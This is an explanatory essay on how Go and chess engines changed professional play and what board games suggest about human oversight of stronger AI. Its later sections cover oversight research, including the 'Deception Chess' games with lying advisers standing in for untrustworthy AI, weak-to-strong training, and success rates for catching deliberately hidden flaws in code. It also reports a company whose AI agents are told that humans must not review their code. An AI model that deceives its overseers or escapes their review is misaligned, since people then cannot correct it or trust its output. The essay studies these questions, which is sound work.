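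The same official believes that engines have led to more fights in the centre. Players follow an engine's sequence until they no longer understand it well enough to continue, and a fight often starts where they leave it. A recommended sequence that is excellent for KataGo can therefore lead a person into positions they can't handle. Shin found this when he prepared to play KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He said that copying its moves led to heavy fighting and easy losses, and that he did better once he built the position in his own way.

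In the final game of that match, KataGo began on a 3-4 point in one corner. Shin knew a reply that always led to similar games and had given him a very high winning chance. After 2 minutes and 25 seconds, he chose a different 3-4 point because he wanted to try something new. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다* (2026) presents his win as a triumph of human free will. However, his winning chance stayed at 99% throughout the game, so he left the studied line without disputing the engine's evaluation, like a chess player with a prepared surprise.

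Training schools are trying to decide how much engine use is good for children. Ryu Dong-wan, a fourth-dan professional who teaches about 30 young players in Seoul, told Kyunghyang Shinmun that an engine gives the answer so quickly and easily that pupils may stop thinking for themselves. He wants them to understand why a move works before they memorise it. Kim Jeong-hyun, a ten-year-old who won a junior title at the 2025 world youth championship, studies a few openings with an engine before tournaments and otherwise hardly uses one. He thinks experience in real games is more important for him.

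### Wider access for women

Elite male training circles historically excluded women, according to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, a summary of the MIT Technology Review article. This was a serious handicap when good training depended on joining the right group. A woman with KataGo can now get stronger analysis of her games than any of those circles could have given her. Several women have since reached the finals of major international tournaments. Choi Jeong was the first, in 2022 (Griffin, 2026, *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*).

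The evidence that engines closed the gap is thin, though having one at home could plausibly have helped someone whom study groups had shut out. Choi Jeong was already winning women's titles before AlphaGo, and a few finals can't show how much of her later success, or anyone else's, came from engines. AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves* also says that more women have climbed the rankings, but gives no figures. Researchers could test this because the Go Ratings site used by Choi and colleagues lists every player's gender and annual ranking. They would need to compare women's progress after 2017 with women's progress before it, and with the progress of men who had also lacked access to the leading groups.

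Players with equal access to an engine may not benefit from it equally. The top tenth of professionals adopted the new patterns more than the bottom tenth, although both could download the same engines. Women who had missed out on good teaching might have gained more from an engine than others, or they might have found its moves harder to learn from because it doesn't explain them.

### Lee Sedol and the answer key

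Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, more than three years after the AlphaGo match. He was 36 and had won 18 international and 32 domestic titles, according to the American Go E-Journal. He later said he could no longer enjoy the game, Artdaily reports in *Defeated by Artificial Intelligence, a legend in the board game Go warns*.

Lee's complaint was about copying the machines' moves as well as losing. He had learned Go as an art in which moves expressed a player's personality and style. "But if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art," he told MIT Technology Review. In The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he accepts that AlphaGo found moves that convention would have kept people from considering. But he asks what purpose professionals serve once the game has "a predetermined answer", since even e-sports players do more than imitate a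 computer. Ke Jie has also said that watching the same openings repeatedly has made professional Go less enjoyable for him.

The figures on standard patterns support Lee on openings. Players had always memorised corner sequences, and teachers had told pupils which ones were correct. But professionals used to choose among many accepted answers, and nobody could prove that a personal favourite was slightly worse. Now anyone can look up how much worse it is. The difference may be far smaller than the mistakes both players will make later, yet professionals have largely given up the old favourites.

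His complaint applies less to the rest of the game. Eight moves in each of the four corners would account for only 32 moves in a game of 215. Players now spend more of their time on the later stages, where they can't prepare an answer for every position. Shin, whose moves match the engine's most often, still plays something else on more than six moves out of ten. Some of those moves are mistakes, but others may be deliberate choices among nearly equal options, and the agreement rate doesn't separate the two.

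Other professionals see the engine as something to study and reject the idea that they can only copy it. Lee Chang-ho, who dominated Go before Lee Sedol, thinks players should work out why an engine recommends a move and make the idea their own, according to Segye Ilbo's *‘인간은 끝났다’던 알파고 쇼크…이세돌 이후 10년, 신진서 290수가 쓴 ‘인간의 반격’* (2026). In a passage from his autobiography quoted in Go Magic's *Learning from Pro autobiographies #4*, Shin writes that a blue spot is merely the correct move, that a brilliant move has to go beyond what the engine calculated, and that real study means looking for such moves. This is difficult because the engine is so much stronger, and players would usually need the engine itself to check whether they had succeeded.

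Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World* responds to the complaint that everyone now imitates AI and that professionals judge each other by how well they do so. Its author had always aimed for the highest level he could personally reach, and a stronger machine did not change that. This defence does not depend on finding moves the engine missed. Most players were never going to be the best in the world, so they already knew that someone else could find better moves. The loss was greater for Lee, who had been at the top.

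Shin shares some of Lee's unease. At an event for the tenth anniversary of the AlphaGo match, he said that everyone now studies with AI, which looks for answers only in order to win. He said players should also ask why they play. He used to think only about the result, but now he wants to play games he can explain.

Lee's view of AI has become more favourable, at least regarding its effect on playing strength. In a statement published by Google DeepMind (2026), he called AlphaGo a preview of the AI era. In September 2026, according to Financial News' *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (2026), he said that Go had shown how quickly people's abilities rise when they understand and learn from AI, and he compared the gap between himself and Shin to that between heaven and earth. This is compatible with his remark about the answer key, published seven months earlier, because he can believe that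 engines have made players stronger and still miss a game in which they had to find the answers themselves.

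## Did players learn from the machines or memorise them?

Lee Sedol said that people's abilities rise quickly when they understand and learn from AI. He was claiming both that professionals play better than before and that they understand more. A player could improve by memorising many of KataGo's moves without understanding more. Tournaments ban engines, so players have to rely on what they remember or understand. But a memorised move helps only in a position the player has studied, or one very like it, while better judgement should also help in positions nobody has seen.

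### Seventy-one years of opening moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals played between 1950 and 2021. (The lead researcher is Minkyu Shin, a marketing scholar, not the player Shin Jin-seo.) For every move, KataGo picked its own choice in the same position and estimated the winning chances after both moves. The score for the player's move is

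Q = 100 − (winning chance after KataGo's move − winning chance after the player's move),

with both chances in per cent. If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance and the player's gives 49%, the player scores 97. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work had found most of the learning there.

Scores stayed nearly flat for 66 years and then climbed after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong public engines in 2017. The analysis adjusts for who was playing, so the climb is not just due to better players replacing weaker ones.

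Professionals also began playing new sequences earlier in the game. For each game, the researchers identified the first move that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database. After AlphaGo, this move suddenly came earlier, even though it should come later as the database grows. That is compatible with professionals settling on fewer corner patterns, because familiar patterns can combine into a whole-board sequence that nobody has played before.

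The paper's title credits the improvement to novelty, but its figures show that novel moves contributed little directly. Before AlphaGo, the first novel move of a game scored 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so novel moves were on average only 0.09 points worse. But each game has at most one such move among its first 60, so novel moves account for only about 3% of the total gain. Novelty may have had a larger indirect effect by leading players into positions they handle better, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether it caused the improvement.

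### Dropping every move that matches

To test whether players had simply memorised KataGo's choices, Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched the engine's first choice, about 40% of all moves. That share does not measure how much of the improvement came from copying. The remaining moves had also improved. A player who had only copied the engine's top moves would play no better when departing from them, so this result rules out the simplest version of the memorisation explanation.

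Memorisation could still affect the result in subtler ways, because removing the moves that match KataGo's changes which positions are left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player's habitual moves lose 4 points in each of five positions and 1 point in each of five others, for an average loss of 2.5 points. The player then memorises KataGo's move in four of the 4-point positions. With those four removed, the average loss over the remaining six is 1.5 points, although the player makes the same moves there as before. Players have most reason to memorise answers where they used to lose most, so this effect could be substantial.

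The filter may also miss some memorised moves. A player may have learned a move from Leela Zero or an older version of KataGo, or may remember the engine's second choice. If the KataGo network that does the grading prefers a different move, the test counts the memorised one as the player's own.

Further tests make pure memorisation less likely. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence not found in any earlier game, yet the quality of play also rose in moves 21 to 50, and in replies to moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Professionals also left known sequences earlier in the game after superhuman engines arrived, even when the researchers added 600,000 moves from engine games to the database and dated them just before that arrival.

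Go players memorise corners more than whole boards, so someone can remember the sequences in all four corners, about 32 moves in total, and still reach a board that nobody has seen. A well-prepared player will also know answers to the opponent's most likely departures from those sequences. Shin and colleagues conclude that memorisation cannot be the "sole explanation". Their evidence supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better judgement.

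### Grading players with their teacher

All these scores come from KataGo, which many professionals train with. A player who chooses KataGo's preferred move scores 100 by definition, whether or not the move is right. If KataGo misjudges a type of position, players who adopt its mistake will appear to improve. The attacks with large rings of stones showed that it does make such mistakes. Grading with Leela Zero instead does little to solve the problem, because Leela Zero also learned from self-play and loses to the same attack.

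In ordinary positions, agreeing with a much stronger player is still very likely to be an improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) offers some support for this from games between people. Over the first 150 moves, winners gave up 3.43 points of winning chance per move compared with Leela Zero's choices, and losers gave up 3.88. The engine's move ratings are therefore related to who wins human games, though the difference is small compared with the variation from move to move.

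Neither comparing the two players in a game nor looking at their results can show whether both are better than their predecessors. When professionals play each other, every win is another professional's loss, so as a group they always score 50%, however much they improve. Results can only show whether one group has gained on another.

### Smaller errors, mostly early in the game

*How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 25,033 games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 750,990 moves by 1,242 professionals. Before the public engine Leela came out in February 2017, the average move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning chance compared with the engine's choice. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.76 points smaller, an improvement of about 30%.

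Big mistakes became rarer too. Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if it lowered the player's winning chance by at least 10 percentage points. Players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer errors a game, and their worst mistake in a game lowered their winning chance by 4 to 7 points less than before. Professionals review their games similarly. Shin Jin-seo called a fall in winning chance from 60% to 40% an error and one from 80% to 20% a critical mistake. An engine immediately shows which move was bad, but the player still has to work out what to do differently in the next game.

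Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed 749,190 moves in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, the published version of the study. Professionals under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. The two age groups had played at a similar and stable level before 2017, so the younger players had not already been improving faster. Choi and colleagues think younger players were more willing and better able to use engines, though the study had no record of who used one. Weaker professionals also improved more than stronger ones, even though the strongest had converged most on the new corner patterns, since players who start with larger errors have more to gain from the same advice.

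Part of this evidence fits memorisation at least as well as judgement. After 2017, the rate of choosing the engine's first move rose by 3.1 percentage points more among younger players than among older ones. The difference was 2.5 points for the engine's top three moves and 1.8 for its top five. On these figures, about two in five of the extra first choices replaced moves that were already in the top five. Players could have made those changes through very fine judgement or by remembering which move the engine had ranked first.

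The younger players' extra gain also faded after the opening. In the 2021 version, it averaged 0.209 points a move over moves 1 to 30 but only 0.053 over moves 1 to 180. If most games lasted 180 moves, the extra gain after the 30th move was about 0.02 points a move. Choi and colleagues point out that someone who plays 100 practice games with an engine will see similar openings 100 times, but a particular later position only once.

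Two comparisons suggest that engines helped players improve. Players in China and South Korea improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points a move more than players in Japan, where people searched the web for AlphaGo far less often. Younger players' chance of winning also rose by about 3 percentage points after the release, a measure that does not depend on an engine's evaluation of their moves. This increase may overstate the engines' contribution, because a teenager in 2015 would normally have become stronger by 2019 even without engines, unlike a forty-year-old.

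### AlphaGo's games or engines at home?

Professionals hardly improved in the first year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee. A 2020 study by Shin and colleagues followed 357 Korean professionals through 1.3 million moves from January 2014 to March 2020. The losses from the players' moves barely changed until October 2017, then clearly fell. Leela Zero came out that month, and programmers began building study tools around it.

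AlphaGo's published games contained only the moves, whereas tools such as Lizzie also displayed an engine's alternative moves, expected replies and winning chances. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn by observing an engine's "reasoning processes" rather than its actions alone. "Reasoning" overstates what these tools display, because they show what the engine would play but don't explain why.

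Military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and professionals in the army could play in about one tournament a month. They had neither the time nor the computers to study with an engine, and their play did not improve. After October 2017, players with access to an engine reduced their average loss by 0.28 points a move relative to this group. Players who served in 2015, before these engines existed, had not fallen behind their colleagues, so army life probably doesn't explain the difference.

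Cheating is an unlikely explanation too, because the data stop in March 2020, before the pandemic moved many events online. The measure does pick up cheating. A 13-year-old professional later confessed to using an engine in an online match in September 2020. In that match she lost an average of 1.02 points a move over the first 50 moves, compared with 2.35 in her other games.

The evidence that AlphaGo's games taught players little is weaker. Between AlphaGo's win and October 2017, players outside the army gained only 0.08 points on those inside it. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.18 points to a gain of 0.34, so the effect could have been as large as the later one. Professionals may also have needed more than a year to absorb AlphaGo's ideas.

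Home engines offered far more material as well as a more informative display. In May 2017 DeepMind released 50 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, whereas Leela Zero could analyse any game a professional had played. Players may have improved mainly because they got so much feedback on their own mistakes, without following the engine's lines very far. The army comparison can't separate these explanations, because conscripts had neither the extra material nor the display.

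Choi and colleagues date the change eight months earlier, to the release of the first Leela, but they estimate a gain of only 0.22 points in the first quarter after that release and much larger gains later. Both sets of results fit a gradual improvement as professionals got better engines and learned how to study with them.

### Harder positions in the middlegame

Shin and colleagues found the improvement in the first 50 moves but not between moves 51 and 140. Middlegame skill may still have improved if the positions became harder. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how entangled positions were in professional games from 1980 to 2026.

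They treat each group of stones and each contested area as a point in a network. To find out how strongly two points depend on each other, they add a stone in a random place many times and record whether KataGo's forecasts of who will own the two points shift together. Their measure, strategic tension, is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths. For n groups that are all linked with the same strength w, it equals

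λ = (n − 1)w,

so tension grows both when the links get stronger and when more groups depend on each other.

Professionals after 2016 played at higher tension than those of 2000 to 2015. At the middlegame peak, their tension was only slightly below Leela Zero's. If their errors stayed at the old level in these more entangled positions, they became better at the middlegame without getting closer to the engine's choices.

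The paper's title claims more than the data support. Tension began to rise after 2008, when professionals could learn little from engines. Choi and colleagues put the rating of Crazy Stone, a leading program of that period, below 2,000, compared with about 3,800 for the best humans. High tension also isn't in itself a sign of skill, since random moves produce the most tension for most of the game. In balanced positions, human error rates still rise steadily through the late middlegame, while engine error rates seem to stay low. Professionals now allow more complicated positions than they used to, but it is less clear that they handle them better.

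### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's concepts

None of the Go studies could record which positions each player had studied. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem because the researchers themselves taught four chess grandmasters. A Lichess blog post, *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

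The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, looked for chess knowledge in AlphaZero's network that people might not have. The network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and the study defined a concept as a pattern in those numbers that helps explain why AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another. The researchers did not need to name the pattern or know in advance what to look for. They kept only concepts that were new, meaning more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones, and teachable, meaning another network could learn them from examples.

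The grandmasters first looked for the best move in positions that illustrated a concept. They then studied AlphaZero's answers and tried new positions with the same concept. They found AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set. Remembering the earlier answers would not have been enough, so the most likely explanation is that they learned something more general from the examples.

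The experiment had only four participants, too few to show much about how large the effect is. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all four would still rise one time in 16. Every grandmaster received the teaching, so the experiment can't show how much they would have improved just by practising on puzzles of this kind. Here again, AlphaZero supplied both the teaching and the moves that counted as correct.

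The researchers kept only the concepts that another network could learn. This probably removed the ones that were hardest to pass on, so success with the rest doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. The grandmasters learned from moves and variations, without an explanation in words. A strong player can learn to recognise a type of move this way and still be unable to say what it achieves.

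### Practising against weaker machines

Chess players trained with computers long before the computers were stronger than grandmasters. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used the gap between 1977, when Western Europeans gained access to chess computers, and 1989, when Soviet players did. This separates players with and without machines more clearly than most of the Go data does, although the two groups also differed in coaching and much else. According to Choi and colleagues' summary, the computers helped weaker players who had few opportunities to train with people. The best players were still stronger than the machines, so the benefit came more from extra practice than from being shown correct moves.

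However, players who trained this way did not learn to exploit human mistakes. The computers of the time made plenty of mistakes, but different ones, such as overlooking a threat just beyond their search depth. Modern engines make so few errors that they offer even less practice at punishing them. A player who wants to find moves that a human opponent will handle badly, as Praggnanandhaa did at the Candidates, has to learn how mainly from human games.

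### What would show understanding?

No player in these studies was asked to explain why a move works. The Go records show that professionals' unaided opening play has improved, but a good move looks the same whether the player worked it out or remembered it. The army comparison shows that access to engines mattered, which would be true whether players learned from the engines or memorised their moves. Only the grandmaster experiment combined known lessons with a test on new positions.

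Chess endings would allow a larger test that does not rely on an engine's grading, because tablebases give proven results. Researchers could compare how often grandmasters in 1985 and in 2025 held drawn endings with seven pieces, leaving out the standard positions that everyone memorises. They would have to allow for today's shorter time limits, but if the newer generation still did better, the improvement would be hard to attribute to bias in the engine's grading or to memorised moves.

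## What do the games suggest about overseeing stronger AI?

Chess and Go players have spent years checking their judgement against machines that play better than they do. People who review the work of AI systems may soon be in the same position, and some writers treat the two games as a preview of what those reviewers will face.

The argument starts with an overseer who can approve or veto a machine's choices. While the machine is mediocre, many vetoes correct real errors. As it improves, its errors become rare but the overseer's stay just as common. The overseer is then wrong in most disagreements, as in the override calculation for freestyle teams. An overseer who gets honest feedback notices this and vetoes less. Eventually they approve everything, and the process produces the same decisions as it would without a human checker, only more slowly.

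Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has applied the argument to programming. In a podcast interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, summarised in Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'*, he said that engineers and AI now do better together than either does alone, but that this period may be "very brief". He cited chess as a precedent, where 15 to 20 years ago a human checking an engine's moves could beat any human or engine playing alone. *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026) dates the interview to 12 February 2026.

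Amodei's dates fit the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, but the record is less clear than his account. Engines playing alone won two of the main tournaments in those years, and nobody has since run the test that would show when the human partner stopped helping. He also sells a programming assistant, so he benefits commercially if people believe its work will soon need no human checker. But he offered the forecast partly as a warning about jobs.

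### Efficient relative to whom?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, makes the argument more precise. He was the main contributor to the explanatory website Arbital, where *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent "efficient" relative to you if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. An agent is epistemically efficient if you can't tell in which direction its estimates will be wrong, and instrumentally efficient if you can't think of a better way to achieve its goals than the one it chooses.

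The stock market is the model for the first part. Share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably say which way, so most people rightly distrust an uncle who boasts that he saw a rise coming. Arbital's example for the second part is chess. Unless you are a grandmaster with hours to think, you should treat a modern chess program as efficient relative to you. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* says that if the program makes a move you thought was poor, you should conclude that it has seen something you missed or that the move you preferred is worse than it looked. The parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes fun of people who resist this conclusion through its hero, Mr. Humman, who ranks himself in the top tier of his town's chess club because of one opening.

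Even engines far stronger than any human don't meet the literal definition of epistemic efficiency. A spectator who recognises a fortress can predict that Stockfish's evaluation will be too high, so Stockfish is not epistemically efficient relative to that spectator. It may still choose the right move, as it did when it ranked Leela's queen sacrifice first. KataGo failed in both its evaluation and its choice of move, since people who had learned the ring attack could predict its blunder and win.

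The KataGo results are a counterexample, from Go, to one Arbital contributor's argument that a program that isn't efficient at chess can't be superhuman at it either. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* makes the same point about chess, arguing that Stockfish beats every human even though it doesn't understand every position better than every human does. Another reader of the Arbital page doubts that efficiency matters much, because the safety problem is the same in kind whether a machine is smarter in some ways or in every way.

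A weaker rule avoids these objections and is more useful to an overseer. It says that an overseer should defer to a much stronger machine unless they can name the type of error they suspect and have seen the machine make it before. Under this rule, a player could doubt Stockfish's evaluation because the position looks like a fortress, but not just because they dislike the move. However, the rule depends on a current list of known errors, and developers have trained or rewritten both Stockfish and KataGo to fix some of these errors. The rule also doesn't help with errors that nobody has found yet.

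### When do people accept a machine's advice?

The preview argument assumes that overseers learn from experience when to approve. Experiments suggest that people often decide on other grounds.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, gave more than 1,100 online workers the same suggestions, labelled as coming from either an AI or a group of other people. The workers' beliefs about how well humans and AI perform a given task affected whether they heeded the advice. Once they did, they used it in much the same way whatever its source. The tasks did not include chess, and public beliefs about AI have changed a great deal since 2021. But the result suggests that people decide whether to listen before they weigh the particular suggestion, so in many cases a reputation for being right could determine whether they listen.

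In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022), Leah Chong and colleagues asked people to accept or reject an AI's suggestions on chess puzzles and tracked their confidence in the AI and in themselves. People's decisions depended more on their confidence in themselves than on their confidence in the AI. When the AI performed badly, people often blamed themselves, and some kept relying on it in what the researchers call a vicious cycle.

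So people can come to defer to a machine that isn't any good. This has done little harm in chess, because someone who loses confidence and copies Stockfish will play better. It would do harm wherever nobody has established that the machine is stronger, and an outsider watching the overseer approve one decision after another could not tell the two situations apart.

The broadest evidence on how well people and AI perform together comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis expresses the difference between the team and whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, in standard deviations, so that results can be compared across tasks.

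| Who was better alone | Team compared with the better member |
|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 |
| The human | +0.46 |
| The AI | −0.54 |

If scores follow a bell curve, −0.54 means that the AI working alone would beat the average team's score about 70% of the time. The pattern matches the freestyle record and Shoresh and Loewenstein's artificial centaurs, in which the weaker partner stopped helping once the gap was large. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when advice about it is wrong.

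Two of the meta-analysis's other findings limit what it shows about oversight. Teams of people and AI usually did better than people working alone, so the loss appears only in comparison with AI working alone. The losses also came from tasks in which people had to make a decision, while tasks in which they created something, such as a text, went better. In addition, the experiments measured average performance, which can understate the value of a person who spoils ten routine cases but prevents one serious disaster.

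Chess has contributed little to this research. Ciancarini and Pareschi list human–AI collaboration and metacognition among the less explored topics in their survey. Metacognition includes knowing how far to trust one's own judgement, which an overseer needs to know.

### One honest adviser and two liars

In all these experiments the adviser was at worst incompetent. *Deception Chess*, a small series of games on the forum LessWrong, tested what happens when some advisers want the player to lose. A weak player faces an opponent who would normally beat him and consults three stronger players, one of whom is honest while the other two secretly try to make him lose. The advisers may not use engines, because they have to be able to explain their reasons, and the player may not watch them play beforehand to find out whom to trust. The setup represents people who ask AI systems for help with a problem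 they can't solve themselves, without knowing which systems will act in their interests.

In the first game, the player, Alex, had a strength of very roughly 800 to 900, and his advisers were around 1500 to 1600. His opponent was a weakened version of the engine Komodo. The game lasted about two and a half hours, and Alex and his advisers discussed the moves in an online chat. Alex won. But when Zane, the organiser and honest adviser, asked him afterwards whom he had believed, Alex put 70% on Aphyer, one of the liars.

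Two moments explain how Alex could be so wrong about his advisers and still win. On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an active queen move. Aphyer, who was lying, also thought it was the best move, so he invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played a quieter move. An engine later showed that the worry was correct, so the liar had saved Alex from a serious mistake. On move 30, Zane suggested a sacrifice that led to a simpler, winning ending, but everyone rejected it because a liar might propose a sacrifice. Alex had a safe alternative and lost nothing by refusing. In a harder position, though, suspecting every adviser would have led him to reject the best advice.

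In the second game, by contrast, the player lost. Max was new to chess, his advisers were rated about 1900, and he was short of time. On move 22 one of the liars urged him to take a rook in the corner with his knight. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder. Max took the rook immediately, lost his queen on the next move, and was checkmated on move 34. Afterwards he said he was sure the adviser who had recommended the capture was lying. He had not realised there were two liars, but when he learned this he identified the second one too, with 90% confidence.

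The two games show that detecting a liar and getting a good decision are different problems. Max read his advisers correctly and knew enough to reject their advice, but he didn't have time to act on what he knew, and he lost. Alex misread his advisers and still won. Aphyer had planned to be honest for most of the game and betray Alex late, but the opponent collapsed before he could. Two games are too few to establish a rate, and Zane never managed to organise more.

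Alex was encouraged to find it much easier to judge whether a suggested move improved his position than to think of the move himself. Many proposals for supervising AI rely on this difference. Max had less of that advantage. His advisers could hardly discuss lines more than a move or two deep with him and fell back on general principles, which a liar can cite as fluently as an honest player. Zane would have liked even Alex's disadvantage to be larger. It was about 700 rating points, close to the 771 between Magnus Carlsen's peak and Stockfish. But ratings measure only who wins, not how much of the stronger player's explanation the weaker one can follow, and Carlsen can presumably follow far more of an engine's line than Alex could of Zane's.

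One reader has suggested running the experiment with language models in all the roles and the advisers backed by chess engines of various strengths. That could produce thousands of games, but it would replace the human judgement that the original experiment was meant to test.

### Teaching a stronger pupil

People who oversee AI systems approve or veto their choices, and also train them by marking answers as good or bad. If the overseers can't tell good answers from bad ones, they may train a worse system. Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a weak model in place of the human and a strong one in place of the future AI.

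One of their tasks was to name the best first move in chess puzzles. They trained a small model on correct solutions and had it label new puzzles, which it did with many mistakes. Then they trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct solutions, which gave the ceiling it could have reached with a perfect teacher. The measure is the share of the gap that the pupil recovered:

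R = (pupil's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

In a made-up example, the teacher solves 40% of the puzzles, the pupil solves 56% and the ceiling is 80%. The pupil has closed 16 of the 40 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, so R is 40%. If the pupil copied all its teacher's mistakes, R would be zero.

On the chess puzzles, R could exceed 40% when teacher and pupil were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest teachers. For a given teacher, R fell as the pupil grew, whereas on the language tasks it generally rose. The chess results are the discouraging part of the paper, though training through a chain of models, each teaching one slightly larger than itself, improved them.

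The models date from 2023 and earlier, so the figures describe a past generation. A later study, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) by Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues, treats oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system and gives each an Elo rating, as in chess. With a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of successful oversight was about 52% when the systems had to debate in front of a judge. It was between 9% and 14% in three other contests, one of which was to spot a deliberately hidden flaw in computer code. The rates fell further as the overseen systems got stronger. The choice of procedure therefore matters as well as the overseer's ability.

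AlphaZero and KataGo never had to learn from a weaker teacher, because the rules determine who has won a game, whatever people think of the moves. For a task with no such result, such as advising a government, somebody has to judge which answers are good, and the limits of that person's judgment then affect what the system learns.

### Approval under a flood of code

Software is the first large profession in which people routinely check the work of capable AI. Programmers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague is supposed to read, comment on and approve before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged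 pull requests per engineer.

The company reached the goal after ten months. By then it attributed about 90% of requests to AI, based on its own labels. Requests had grown to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
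| A human review that included a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total number of requests also tripled. If the earlier shares held in early 2025, then 11 of every 100 requests at that time had no human reviewer. For every 100 requests then, there are now 310, and about 99 of those have no human reviewer, a ninefold increase. People also comment on more requests than before, about 65 compared with 39. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but roughly doubled their silent approvals.

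This looks like the end state of the preview argument, but the company reached it for a different reason. Chess players gave up their vetoes after thousands of games had shown the vetoes to be mistakes. He and colleagues report no comparable demonstration that the AI's code was better than the reviewers' judgement of it. The reviewers had more to review than they had time for. The freestyle organisers responded to the same problem by giving teams more time, but a company with a speed target has an incentive to give reviewers less.

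The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written request with a bug fix than with a new feature. This counts against a sudden collapse in code quality, but both measures are coarse. They miss security holes, outages and code that nobody will understand in two years, and developers may have used AI mainly for the safer changes. The data also come from only one company, with unlimited AI budgets and unusually keen management.

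In open-source projects, how often someone else reviews the code depends on who submits it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and development. From early 2024 to mid-2026, people other than the author consistently reviewed about 80% of code submissions that showed no sign of AI. The typical rate for submissions with signs of AI was about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap vanished when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people caused it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for its most heavily automated contributors, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

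Programmers disagree about whether to resist this. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that regards human deliberation as the bottleneck and another that wants people accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has fully adopted the first position and instructs its AI agents that humans must not review code. Others reply that people should "own the merge button", meaning that a person should decide whether to accept each change. But a person who accepts a change without reading it is responsible for it while knowing no more about it than StrongDM knows about its unreviewed code.

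### What a game leaves out

It is unclear how far to generalise from board games, because they differ from most work in several ways that have conflicting implications for overseeing stronger AI.

People know that Stockfish is stronger than they are because every game has an undisputed result and an engine can play thousands of games in a day. Most professional judgements are harder to score. A business strategy is tried once, and its success may depend more on the economy than on the quality of the strategy. Where results are this unclear, it will take longer to show that a machine is better than people, so human vetoes may remain defensible for longer than they did in chess. But people may also defer to a machine before anyone has shown that it is better, and if that is a mistake, they will have no evidence of it as clear as a lost game.

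Games also have a fixed and narrow set of legal moves. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* cites AlphaZero as reassuring, because experts could still explain its best moves after seeing them and because it lost 24 of its 1,200 games against Stockfish. In a reply, the economist Matt Clancy suggests that chess may be too constrained for a stronger player to discover radically new ideas, and that Go would be a better test. Go partly supports his view, since professionals could not at first judge move 37 and later gave up most of their favourite corner patterns. An AI working on an open-ended problem might make many more such choices, which its overseers could neither refute nor understand.

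A chess player who distrusts one engine can consult another with a different design. The company that He and colleagues studied uses a similar safeguard, having AI review what AI has written. How much this helps depends on whether the author and the reviewer make different mistakes. KataGo and its rivals made the same mistake when they faced the ring attack.

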